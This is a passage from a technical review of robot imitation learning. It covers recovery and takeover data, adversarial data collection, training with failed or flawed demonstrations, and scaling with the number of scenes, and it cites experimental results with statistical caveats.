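In *Recova* (2026), DAgger-style training with human takeovers raised a robot's average success rate on four tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, operators took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. This before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of having more data.

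*TimelyDAgger* (2026) isolates the effect of when an expert takes over from the controller. In a simulated drawer-opening task, the expert took over at one of six fixed moments, and every controller trained on the same amount of expert data. Controllers succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An immediate takeover is close to an ordinary demonstration, so it probably adds few of the states that the controller reaches by itself. On a real robot, however, waiting longer risks breaking something.

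The operator's skill also matters. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful run and the unskilled one 125. After an hour, HG-DAgger averaged 63% success across the two operators, but the confidence interval extended down to 40%. With only one training run per operator, we can't tell how much of that spread comes from skill rather than luck.

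In *I3L* (2026), three operators of varying experience each taught a robot to hang up a mug. Over three rounds, the share of time under human control fell for all three operators, from 34.6% to 19.9% for one but only from 16.4% to 14.7% for another. This measure depends on each operator's patience as well as on the controller, so it is weaker evidence than a success rate.

Even people who know the equipment give noisy corrections. Eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026) supervised simulated robots on three tasks. According to reference estimates of how good each action was, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Plain behaviour cloning imitates all corrections equally, including those that were no better than the robot's own action.

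### Going back before going forward

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary takeovers also contain the wrong mix of behaviour. An operator who steps in usually tries to finish the current step from wherever the robot is. Hu and colleagues call this a correction segment. In a recovery segment, the operator instead returns the robot to a familiar earlier state. More exactly, if the takeover begins at time t, a recovery segment ends among states that the demonstrations visited before t, and a correction segment ends among states they visited later.

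RaC has two rules for operators:

- **Recover, then correct.** Every takeover first returns the robot to a familiar state, then completes the current step from there.
- **Stop after the takeover.** The run ends once the correction is complete, even if later steps of the task remain.

A recovery segment undoes progress, so it is a suboptimal demonstration of the task. Hu and colleagues think it is still worth learning because going back usually takes less precision than going forward. When a robot puts a shirt on a hanger, it can start from almost any position with the hanger held above the shirt, but only a narrow range of movements gets the hanger into the collar. The robot can therefore learn from relatively few examples to pull back after a failed insertion, which returns it to a situation that its demonstrations already cover well.

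A small calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the robot gets back to a good starting position with probability r. If it can keep trying, its chance P of eventually completing the step satisfies P = p + (1 − p)rP, so

$$P=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,r}$$

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p = 0.8 and the robot cannot recover from a failure, it completes a five-step task 33% of the time. If it can recover from a failed attempt and try again with probability r = 0.9, the probability P of eventually completing each step rises to about 0.98, and the robot completes the task 88% of the time, although p is unchanged. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true of a controller that repeats the same bad grasp and so gains nothing from trying again.

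The second rule, ending the run after a takeover, leaves more of the operator's time for early steps, on which the later ones depend. If the run continued, the later steps would start from states that the human had helped to reach and that the controller might not reach alone.

Hu and colleagues used a two-armed robot on three real-world tasks of five to seven steps each: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeaway box. They began with ordinary demonstrations and then ran 6 to 10 rounds of human takeovers. A display guided the operators by showing where the grippers had spent their time in the original demonstrations. The team tested each controller on 60 runs per task and also ran 100 trials on a simulated assembly task.

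On shirt hanging, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of runs after 5 hours of data. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system, reached 75% on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. GR-3, a vision-language-action model (a large controller that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions), reached about 64% with 116 hours. The claim that RaC needs ten times less data is based on these comparisons.

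That figure is hard to interpret because the robots, controllers and operators all differed. GR-3 also had to turn its base towards the rack, and Hu and colleagues estimated its success rate by measuring bars in a published chart. Their own comparison with full demonstrations is more informative because it used the same robot. RaC needed at most half as much data to reach the same performance, but they had the resources to test this only on shirt hanging. The human data budget also leaves out some supervision, because it excludes runs that the controller completed alone, even though these were added to the training set. With 60 runs, the 95% interval around 78.3% extends from about 66% to 87%, so RaC matched ALOHA Unleashed but did not clearly beat it.

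RaC also did better than HG-DAgger, which did better than full demonstrations. In the simulated task, Hu and colleagues found that without the first rule, operators recorded 3 to 10 times as many correction frames as recovery frames, and recoveries became rarer in later rounds. With the rule, the ratio stayed between 1 and 2. Ending the run after a takeover also improved performance for a given amount of data, even without the first rule.

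### Do the retries cause the success?

Across rounds of RaC training, controllers' success rates rose roughly linearly with the number of recovery manoeuvres they made in successful runs. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But later controllers had also trained on more corrections and more successful runs, so the correlation doesn't show how much the recoveries contributed. *RePO-VLA* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the quantity of recovery data matters. Its towel-folding robot succeeded in 30% of runs with the initial amount of recovery data, 60% with twice as much and 70% with four times as much.

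Some failed runs would succeed on a second try without help. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) measures this in simulation by repeating failed runs from the same random seed. In one test, 63.5% of the failures became successes with an intervention, but 43.2% did so on a plain repeat, so the intervention accounted for only about 20 percentage points.

Retreating at the wrong moment can make a run fail. In *ACRO* (2026), rewinding the robot on a fixed schedule rescued 50 runs but caused 57 to fail that would have succeeded. RaC's controllers have to learn from the takeovers when to retreat, which is another reason operator timing matters.

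### Disturbing the scene while a person works

Takeovers cover mistakes that a controller actually makes, with real friction and contact, but only that controller's mistakes. *RoboRecover* (2026) found that one controller may be able to recover from a state where another fails, so corrections collected for one controller could be partly wasted on another.

In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), two people create the difficulties without a learned controller. One operates the robot and has to adapt when the other moves the target just before the gripper reaches it, shifts the container or changes the instruction halfway through. A run took 40 seconds, compared with 25 for an ordinary demonstration, plus extra time for labelling, but it produced more frames, so the time per frame was about the same.

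At the most difficult table height, a vision-language-action model succeeded in 72% of runs when trained on the disturbed data, compared with 13% when trained on ordinary data. Each task had only 10 runs. The disturbed data also included several table heights and the ordinary data did not, which may explain much of this gap. A smaller controller trained on disturbed demonstrations moved back and forth while grasping, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to its limited capacity.

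*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a larger scale and called the resulting dataset β-Data. The second person, the adversary, may do anything the operator can undo, such as taking a packed item out of its box or rejoining two LEGO bricks the operator has just separated. The adversary therefore decides where the difficulty occurs, and the operator responds sensibly and carries on towards the goal without a reset. In simulation, a program played the adversary.

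Kshitiz and colleagues trained π0.5, an openly available vision-language-action model, on either β-Data or ordinary demonstrations. The two datasets for each task had about the same number of hours, and both versions of the controller had two further aids:

- **Local labels.** Each part of a recording has an instruction describing what the operator achieved there, such as "pack the sugar box into the medium tray". During tests, a separate planner supplies instructions of this kind.
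- **Action history.** The controller receives its last 120 actions along with the current camera images. After a failed grasp the scene may look the same as before, and this record helps the controller tell the two situations apart.

The simulated tests had 20 packing tasks with 50 runs each. Overall success was 54.7% with ordinary demonstrations and 69.7% with β-Data. On the long tasks absent from training, which often required moving already packed items, success rose from 39.2% to 57.6%.

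On real robots, both controllers had 20 runs per task. None of the exact configurations had appeared in training:

| Task | Successes with ordinary demonstrations | Successes with β-Data |
|---|---|---|
| Take apart and sort one LEGO structure | 5 | 19 |
| Take apart and sort two LEGO structures | 2 | 6 |
| Pack nine groceries | 4 | 12 |
| Fold trousers | 3 | 14 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 5 | 9 |

The differences for one LEGO structure and for trousers are too large to be explained by chance variation between test runs. The four-run differences for two other structures and for the T-shirt could easily be chance. All five rows show a difference in the same direction, across three robots, which makes the overall result more convincing than any single row. Kshitiz and colleagues trained each simulated controller only once, so their simulation results don't show how much retraining would change them.

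Recordings of the tests suggest why the data helped. When a jar was lying on its side, the controller trained on ordinary demonstrations kept repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its retries were not independent. The β-Data controller instead dropped the jar, then picked it up across its body with the other gripper. Movement also seems harder than planning. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, planned the LEGO task correctly when it controlled the arms directly, but it completed only one of nine runs, and that run took 88 minutes.

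β-Data was worse when there was very little of it. With 0.65 hours of data, success on the unfamiliar simulated tasks was 6.0%, against 16.5% for ordinary demonstrations. With 1.3 hours the order had reversed, to 43.2% and 26.8%. From then on, β-Data was worth roughly twice as many hours of ordinary data. A controller probably needs enough examples of the task itself before examples of trouble become useful.

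### Separating the data from the labels and the history

Since both controllers in the main comparison had local labels and action history, the gap between them comes from the data. Kshitiz and colleagues also removed each aid in turn. These are the success rates on the unfamiliar long tasks:

| Version | Ordinary demonstrations | β-Data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aids | 39.2% | 57.6% | 18.4 points |
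| No action history | About 35% | 41.6% | About 6 points |
| Whole-task instruction instead of local labels | 4.8% | 20.0% | 15.2 points |

Most of the benefit of β-Data on these tasks disappears without the history. The disturbed recordings contain many different responses to similar-looking scenes, so their coverage is less useful to a controller that must choose among those responses from the current images alone.

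Local labels have a larger effect than the choice of dataset. They raise success by more than 30 points for both datasets, but part of that gain comes from the planner, which supplies the robot's next step during the test. On unfamiliar tasks of medium length, β-Data made the most difference without this help. When the robot had only a whole-task instruction, it succeeded 62.5% of the time with β-Data and 2.5% with the other dataset. With local instructions, the rates were 91.5% and 71.0%.

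Making the controller's actions more varied did not have the same effect. Kshitiz and colleagues trained a controller on the ordinary data with PostBC, which broadens behaviour according to how uncertain the demonstrator's actions are. The controller succeeded in 64.0% of runs on the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 62.7% for plain training and 79.2% for β-Data. The disturbed recordings also contain more kinds of transition between object locations, which may help the controllers more than varied actions alone.

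### Learning from practice

A controller that can recover from off-nominal states should also be easier to improve through practice, because more of its attempts succeed. Kshitiz and colleagues had each controller attempt a task repeatedly, added its successful runs to the training data and retrained it.

On the real packing task, the β-Data controller needed 28 attempts to collect 20 successes, and its score then rose from 12 to 17 out of 20. The other controller needed 82 attempts and its score stayed at 4 out of 20, though it packed more items per run than before. In 11 of 20 runs before practice, this second controller packed a bag of chips when told to pack a toy yak. After practice, it knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of 20 runs, and in half of those it went on to pack a packet of gum instead.

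In simulation, practice on the unfamiliar long tasks raised the β-Data controller's success rate from 57.6% to 73.2% and the ordinary controller's from 39.2% to 52.0%. To collect 50 successes per task, the β-Data controller needed an average of 160 attempts and the ordinary controller needed 3,810. Much of that difference probably comes from two tasks on which the ordinary controller's initial success rates were 2% and 4%.

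Kshitiz and colleagues also estimate that the β-Data controller learns more from each successful run, even after allowing for its higher starting point. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 95% intervals for the two estimates, 0.43 (0.09 to 0.74) and 0.20 (0.02 to 0.48), overlap heavily.

### Videos of people recovering with their own hands

Recovery data takes a lot of work to collect on a robot, because someone has to put the robot into a bad state, operate it carefully and tidy up afterwards. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced part of this data with first-person videos of people setting up a failure and fixing it by hand. An operator could record about 517 of these videos an hour, compared with 49 recoveries on the robot.

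A hand moves differently from a gripper, so the robot can't copy the videos directly. EgoRecovery takes only two things from them: whether the scene calls for a recovery, and how large the remaining correction is over the next short period. It leaves out the direction of movement, which the robot learns from its own recordings. If H is the robot's internal features just before it chooses an action, the method changes them to

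$$\tilde H = H + p\,\bigl(H\odot\Gamma(c)+B(c)\bigr)$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the robot needs to recover, c describes the predicted size of the correction, Γ and B are learned functions, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. When p is near zero, the robot acts as it normally would.

Ge and colleagues tested four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. Every version started with 50 ordinary robot demonstrations per task. The percentages come from 80 runs each, 20 per task:

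| Added training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human recovery videos | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 videos of ordinary human success | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recovery videos | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data, using EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

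The videos help little unless the data also include some robot recoveries, which show how the corrections translate into gripper movements. With those recoveries included, even videos of ordinary success help. When the data were simply mixed, recovery videos led to only five more successes than ordinary videos in 80 runs started from failed states. The content of the videos therefore mattered less than one might expect until Ge and colleagues changed how the controller used it.

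If ten human videos count as one robot recovery in collection effort, 50 robot recoveries and 300 videos are equivalent to 80 robot recoveries. EgoRecovery trained on this mixture succeeded in 85.0% of runs from failed starts, compared with 60.0% for training on the 80 robot recoveries alone. An equivalent mixture of 20 robot recoveries and 600 videos gave 75.0%. Predicting when to recover also helped from normal starts, where success fell from 80% to 70% when the correction signal was always on.

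People staged the failures in both training and testing, and the test failures were of the same types as the training failures. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can recover from familiar kinds of slipped or misplaced objects, but not how it would handle situations caused by its own mistakes.

### Short corrections from an AI teacher

Another way to save human effort is to have an AI model supply the corrections. Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, did this in simulation, where a program can restore any moment of a failed run exactly:

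1. An AI model examines the failed run and picks a moment when a correction could still help.
2. A general-purpose AI model controls the simulated robot from that moment until it has fixed the immediate problem, for example by getting a firm grip on the object.
3. The original controller continues from there. If it soon gets stuck or undoes the progress, the program restores the end of the correction and the AI teacher extends it.
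4. An AI evaluator grades every action in the finished correction, and training uses only the unbroken stretches with good grades.

RaC ends a correction when the current step is complete. Here the length of a correction depends on what the learner can already do, so the teacher doesn't demonstrate steps the learner would have managed anyway.

Zhang tested corrections from a teacher on π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. The controller failed in 67 of 300 training scenes, and the teacher produced 27 usable corrections, which made up about 1.5% of the actions in the new training mixture. The controller succeeded in 77 of 100 validation scenes before further training, 78 after more training on the original data, and 88 after training with the corrections. In an earlier experiment, a smaller controller succeeded in 112 out of 130 cases after training with 26 corrections, compared with 102 after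 the same amount of extra training on the original data.

Gains of this size from so few corrections are promising, but the evidence is weak. In the π0 experiment, the corrections turned 18 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time (p = 0.0755). For the smaller controller, with 16 gains and 6 losses, the figure is about 5%. Zhang trained each version only once and had used the same 100 scenes to choose the starting version of π0. In the earlier experiment, the teacher could read exact object positions from the simulator.

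The method is named for repeating the cycle, so that each new controller's failures determine the next corrections. Zhang ran only one round in each experiment, so it is unknown whether more rounds would bring further gains. A real robot would also need a way to restore the situation before the mistake, which may be impossible if a drink has spilled or a bag has torn.

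## Training sets that keep mistakes and failed attempts

Robot laboratories accumulate failed runs because operators drop things while recording demonstrations and controllers fail many of their tests. These recordings contain off-nominal states that nobody had to stage, but researchers often discard them because behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, including the mistakes. If a robot reached too far and knocked over a cup, the recording includes the fallen cup, but a controller trained on it also learns to reach too far.

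Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. The share of recorded time is probably even smaller, because an episode may contain just a few seconds of recovery.

Simply adding flawed runs to the training set can teach the controller their mistakes. Suppose that just before a grasp, the gripper descends to the right height in 70% of the recordings and stops 3 cm too high in the other 30%. A controller trained to minimise squared error learns the average height, so it stops 0.9 cm too high and may miss every time. A controller that can represent several possible actions, as many recent ones can, instead repeats the bad grasp in about 30% of its attempts.

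A failed run usually has some good parts. An operator who knocks over a cup may have approached it perfectly, and may have stood it up again before running out of time. Researchers have tried to use these parts by labelling the flaws, scoring individual actions, and picking out the stretches that lead back to familiar states.

### Labelling the flaws

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, kept flawed runs and gave the controller information about their quality. Their controller is a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters, built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its training data includes clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and runs that earlier models produced during tests. The written prompt for a training example can include these labels:

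- **Speed:** the length of the run in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
- **Quality:** a human score from 1 to 5 for the whole run.
- **Mistake:** whether the robot made an error in this particular stretch, such as missing a grasp. People mark these stretches roughly.

The model learns how actions differ between labels. When the model is used, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recorded runs reached.

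Training leaves out all these labels in 15% of examples, so the model can also act without them. Ai and colleagues use this to exaggerate the labels' effect. The model produces an action by refining random numbers in several steps, and each step can follow the direction

$$g_{\text{labels}}+\beta\,(g_{\text{labels}}-g_{\text{none}})$$

where the two g's are the directions the model would choose with and without the labels, and β is between 1.3 and 2.2. As a rough one-number illustration, if the model would move the gripper 8 mm without the labels and 10 mm with them, β = 1.7 gives 13.4 mm.

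The full model did better at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry than both a version trained without the labels and one trained without the earlier models' test runs. The gaps were largest in throughput, the number of successes per hour. The labels therefore helped, but the second comparison is harder to interpret. The test runs included skilled runs by specialised controllers, so removing them took away good examples along with bad ones.

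Ai and colleagues tested the labels more closely using human recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts, which they ranked by speed and fold quality. They trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on the whole set, each with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the set grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Adding the worse recordings without labels could make the model worse.

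Each pair of models saw the same recordings, so the labels explain the difference between them. The improvement with a larger set is weaker evidence about the effect of flawed recordings, because the larger set also contained more folding. An equal number of extra good recordings might have helped more. The ranking measured speed and neatness, so the experiment provides little evidence about recovery after a serious mistake.

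The labels could discourage recovery in some cases. If a robot drops a shirt and picks it up again, the pick-up can be labeled "no mistake", but the whole run may still get a quality score of 3. Asking for quality 5 could then make the controller less likely to imitate such pick-ups.

### Scoring each action

A human annotator can easily miss the action that caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot struggling to insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot may have made its mistake much earlier, by grasping the handle at the wrong angle. If the annotator marked only the failed insertion, the bad grasp would stay in the data as an action to copy.

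Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, trains a second model to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. The negative of this number is the value V of the situation, and the score of an action is the change in value:

$$A = V(\text{after})-V(\text{before})$$

Suppose the model predicts 300 remaining steps before the robot grasps the handle. A crooked grasp that raises the prediction to 450 scores −150, while a good grasp that lowers it to 250 scores +50. The crooked grasp gets a negative score even though the insertion fails much later.

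RECAP keeps good and bad actions in the training set and labels them accordingly. In use, the controller is prompted for good actions. The training data also includes human takeovers, which show what to do after a mistake. Labels alone cannot show this, because marking an action as bad does not identify a better one.

*π\*₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) reports that RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. According to Physical Intelligence, the final controllers succeeded over 90% of the time. One made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

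These are substantial gains on useful tasks, but the last stage of training added successful practice, failed practice and human corrections together, so we can't tell how much the failures contributed. The successes and corrections might have produced much of the improvement on their own.

### Keeping the stretches that lead back

*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents ILID, a method that evaluates actions by the states they lead to. If a flawed run reaches a state that the expert also visited, the actions just before that state are probably useful, even if the expert never took them.

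ILID first trains a classifier to recognise expert states. When the classifier finds one in a flawed run, ILID keeps up to K of the preceding state-action pairs. The controller then learns from the expert data and these extra pairs, except those in states that the expert data already covers. Without that exception, clumsy actions interfered with the expert's, and training became ineffective and unstable. Increasing K improved performance at first and then made little difference.

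Yue and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified problem with a finite number of states and deterministic dynamics. In it, each extra recording moves from a possible starting state to one of the expert's starting states in a single step. For a run of T steps,

$$\text{extra cost} \le T\varepsilon_o+(\delta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon_e(1-\varepsilon_s)}$$

The ε's are the probabilities that a starting state is missing from the expert data (ε_e), from the extra recordings (ε_s) or from both (ε_o). δ is the largest difference between the expert's results from two starting states.

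Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the expert data misses 10% of starting states, and δ is 5. If the extra recordings cover every start, the bound is about 1.9. Without them, the controller has to act arbitrarily from the unfamiliar starts, and its average loss could reach 100. So the extra recordings can be poor examples of the task as a whole, as long as they show how to return to states the expert data covers.

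ILID did better than all six alternatives on 20 of 21 simulated tasks. The training data contained as few as one expert run alongside 1,000 poor ones. On a scale where 100 matches the expert, a robot arm lifting an object using camera images scored 48.5 with expert data alone, 28.9 with plain mixing and 90.4 with ILID.

ILID depends on flawed runs that reach expert states. If every failed run ends with the cup on the floor, the data may contain no path back to an expert state for ILID to keep.

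### Joining pieces from different runs

The steps of a recovery may also be spread across several recordings. One might show a robot turning over a part that lies on its side, and another might show it moving an upright part into position. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) introduces RISE, which joins such steps using offline reinforcement learning. This kind of learning uses recordings and a reward for each action, without practice during training. RISE gives every expert action a reward of 1 and every other action 0, which avoids having to design a reward.

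It then estimates the long-term value Q of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′:

$$Q(s,a)\approx\begin{cases}1+\gamma V(s') & \text{for an expert action}\\ \gamma V(s') & \text{for any other action}\end{cases}$$

V is close to the highest value of any recorded action in a state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the expert data continues indefinitely, an expert state is worth 10. A non-expert action that leads there directly is worth 9, and one that leads there in two steps is worth 8.1. An action is worth 0 if the recordings never lead from it to an expert state. In use, RISE proposes several actions that resemble the recorded ones and executes the one with the highest value.

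When states are continuous, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so there may be no place to join them. RISE makes the proposed actions vary smoothly with the state and copies actions between states whose camera images look similar, so the controller can select an action from a nearby recording.

Huang and colleagues tested RISE with failed or clumsy attempts and with "play" data, in which a person moves objects around without trying to finish the task. In the play tests, the robot had to start from a wider range of positions than the expert demonstrations covered. These are the success rates, in percent:

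| Task | Expert data only | Plain mixing | ILID | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With failed or clumsy attempts* | | | | |
| Square peg, simulated | 8.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| Mug clean-up, simulated | 31.3 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 40.7 |
| Assembly with a tipped part, simulated | 20.0 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 36.0 |
| Furniture leg, real robot | 25.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| *With play data* | | | | |
| Square peg, simulated | 18.7 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 50.7 |
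| Assembly, simulated | 14.7 | 2.0 | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| Assembly with a tipped part, simulated | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 51.3 |
| Threading, simulated | 17.3 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| Lampshade, real robot | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 82.5 |
| Cloth folding, real robot | 0.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

The play results are good evidence that flawed data can widen the range of states a controller handles. The benefit of joining recordings is clearest for the tipped part, because the robot must turn it over before it can continue. For threading, the margin over ILID is small.

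Huang and colleagues describe a considerable drop in performance when a controller imitates a mixture of good and poor attempts, but this happened only with the furniture leg. On the simulated square peg, plain mixing raised success from 8% to 34%, possibly because the failed attempts contained enough correct actions to outweigh the bad ones.

RISE can also reuse a controller's own test runs by adding the successes to the expert set and the failures to the other set. Over two rounds, the success rate rose from 26.3% to 49.0% on simulated assembly and from 20% to 60% on the lampshade. As with RECAP, the failures and the new successes were added together, so some or all of the gain may come from the successes.

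Smoothing treats nearby states alike, which helps a robot push a lampshade back into place but can remove the precision that a tight insertion requires. Huang and colleagues note that the user has to know which parts of the data must stay precise. They also found cases where the good and poor recordings did not overlap even after smoothing.

### When added failures made controllers worse

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with labelled failures. LEAF is a set of 40 simulated tasks in which the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason, such as a key that turns in only one direction. General-purpose AI models controlled a robot arm on these tasks and produced a large collection of successful and failed runs.

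Xie and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models on the recordings: π0.5, and DM0.5-MEM, which also remembers earlier camera images from the same attempt. One version of each learned only from successes. The other also learned from failures, with the outcome of each run written in its instruction, and received the "success" label in use. The total amount of training was the same. This table gives the number of scenes solved within three attempts:

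| Controller | New scenes (of 31), successes only | New scenes, with failures | Training scenes (of 62), successes only | Training scenes, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 | 14 | 6 |

Any one of the differences on new scenes could be due to chance, but all six comparisons go the same way, so there is no sign that the failures helped. Results on the first attempt alone were similar, except that π0.5 after 30,000 steps solved three new scenes when trained with failures and two when trained without them.

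When the number of training steps is fixed, each step on a failure means one fewer on a success. Failures outnumber successes by more than two to one in the released collection as a whole, so this reduction could be large. Xie and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the cause. Repeating the experiment with the same number of steps on successes in both versions would show whether the failures themselves did harm.

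The labels were also cruder than those in π0.7. A run that went perfectly until its last action was labeled "failure" throughout, so the label did not identify which actions to avoid. In 87% of the runs where GPT-6 Astra solved a task at the first attempt, it made an error and then repaired it. The success-only data therefore already included mistakes followed by useful corrections, which leaves less for the failed runs to add.

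Another approach is to remove demonstrations that make the controller worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID, which traces a controller's successes and failures back to individual demonstrations. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the outcome would change if one demonstration had slightly more weight in training. This avoids retraining the controller once for every demonstration.

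CUPID scores demonstrations by how much they help the controller succeed, so a run with a dropped cup and a good recovery could score higher than a neat one. But the scores depend on the test runs. If no cup falls during testing, a demonstration of how to pick up a fallen one may look useless.

### Separating coverage from quantity and quality

Flawed recordings seem to help most when the expert data covers a small region and the flawed runs include paths back to it, as in the RISE play tests, and least when they replace successful runs within a limited training budget. It is less clear how much of any gain comes from coverage, because adding recordings usually also changes the amount of data and its average quality.

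In one comparison, Ai and colleagues held the amount of data fixed. They removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks from one model's training set, and a random 20% from another's. The first model did significantly worse on short tasks that neither had trained on. Variety therefore mattered as well as quantity, but the variety was in the tasks rather than in the mistakes made during one task.

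To isolate the effect of mistakes, researchers could train two controllers on the same set of successful runs, adding flawed runs for one and an equal amount of clean runs for the other. Both controllers would need to train on the original successes equally often. Testing them from normal states and from failure states would then show whether the flawed runs improved recovery and whether they worsened ordinary performance.

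An earlier study in offline reinforcement learning comes fairly close to this for disturbances. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, trained simulated walking robots on recordings from a skilled controller, from a half-trained one, or from both. They then multiplied the force at each joint by a factor that stayed the same for the whole run, as a faulty motor might. The factors were either random or the worst that a search program could find. The table shows average scores across three learning methods:

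| Robot | Training data | No disturbance | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Skilled | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Both* | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 |
| Hopper | Half-trained | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| Half-Cheetah | Skilled | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Half-Cheetah | Both | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| Half-Cheetah | Half-trained | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| Ant | Skilled | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
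| Ant | Both | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 |
| Ant | Half-trained | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |

*The two disturbed averages in this row follow from the results for the separate methods, which the paper's printed averages do not match.

The mixed data gave better worst-case scores than the skilled data for all three robots, but it was also twice the size. The half-trained data was the same size as the skilled data and gave even better worst-case scores than the mixed data, so size can't explain the whole effect. Under random disturbances, only Ant benefited from either the mixed or the half-trained data.

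Ayabe and colleagues attribute the worst-case gains to broader coverage of states and actions. That is plausible, but the robots trained on data from half-trained controllers also scored lower without disturbances, especially Half-Cheetah. They may have walked more slowly, and a slow gait could be easier to keep stable regardless of what the data covers.

They also tried to add coverage artificially by changing the actions in the skilled recordings. Random changes brought no clear improvement, and worst-case changes reduced the Half-Cheetah score without disturbances from 10,814 to 857. Unlike a failed run, which records what actually happened next, the altered recordings still showed the results of the original actions, so the robot could not learn what a disturbance does or how to respond to it.

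## Experiments that vary the number of rooms, objects and layouts

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can encounter states outside its training data before it makes any mistake. To study how to prepare a controller for this, researchers keep the task and training method fixed, vary the number of distinct scenes in the demonstrations, and test in scenes absent from them. Adding scenes usually adds demonstrations too, so careful experiments also vary the number of demonstrations per scene. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, notes that such controlled studies are still rare.

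### Thirty-two rooms and thirty-two objects

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran a large experiment of this kind on a real arm, with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs. They concentrated on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a drinks bottle, tilts it into a mug and sets it on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, sometimes after nudging the mouse straight. People recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they didn't have to take the robot to every room.

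For each task, the team collected three datasets: 32 objects in one room, one object in 32 rooms, and 32 rooms each with a different object. They aimed for 120 demonstrations per object, room or room-object pair, and about 90% were usable. They then trained behaviour-cloned controllers on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these scenes, using between one in 32 and all of the demonstrations. This gave 21 controllers per dataset. Larger datasets got more training steps so that every controller could finish learning.

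Each controller had 40 test runs, spread over eight new rooms or eight new objects. When both were new, the 40 runs covered eight new rooms with two new objects in each. A tester gave each step of the task 0 to 3 points. For example, placing the mouse earned 3 points if it was securely on the pad, 2 if it was partly on the pad, 1 if it landed outside, and 0 if the gripper never moved towards the pad. Dividing the total by the maximum gives a score between 0 and 1. The testers ran the controllers in shuffled order from the same starting positions, without knowing which controller they were running.

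When the training data increased from one room-object pair to 32, scores in new rooms with new objects rose from 0.05 to 0.88 for pouring and from 0.13 to 0.92 for the mouse task.

### What the power law means

Lin and colleagues describe the improvement with a power law. If X is the number of training pairs and Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, then

$$Y=\beta X^{\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope α. Fitting the line to the published mouse scores gives

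$$Y=1.263\,X^{-0.683}$$

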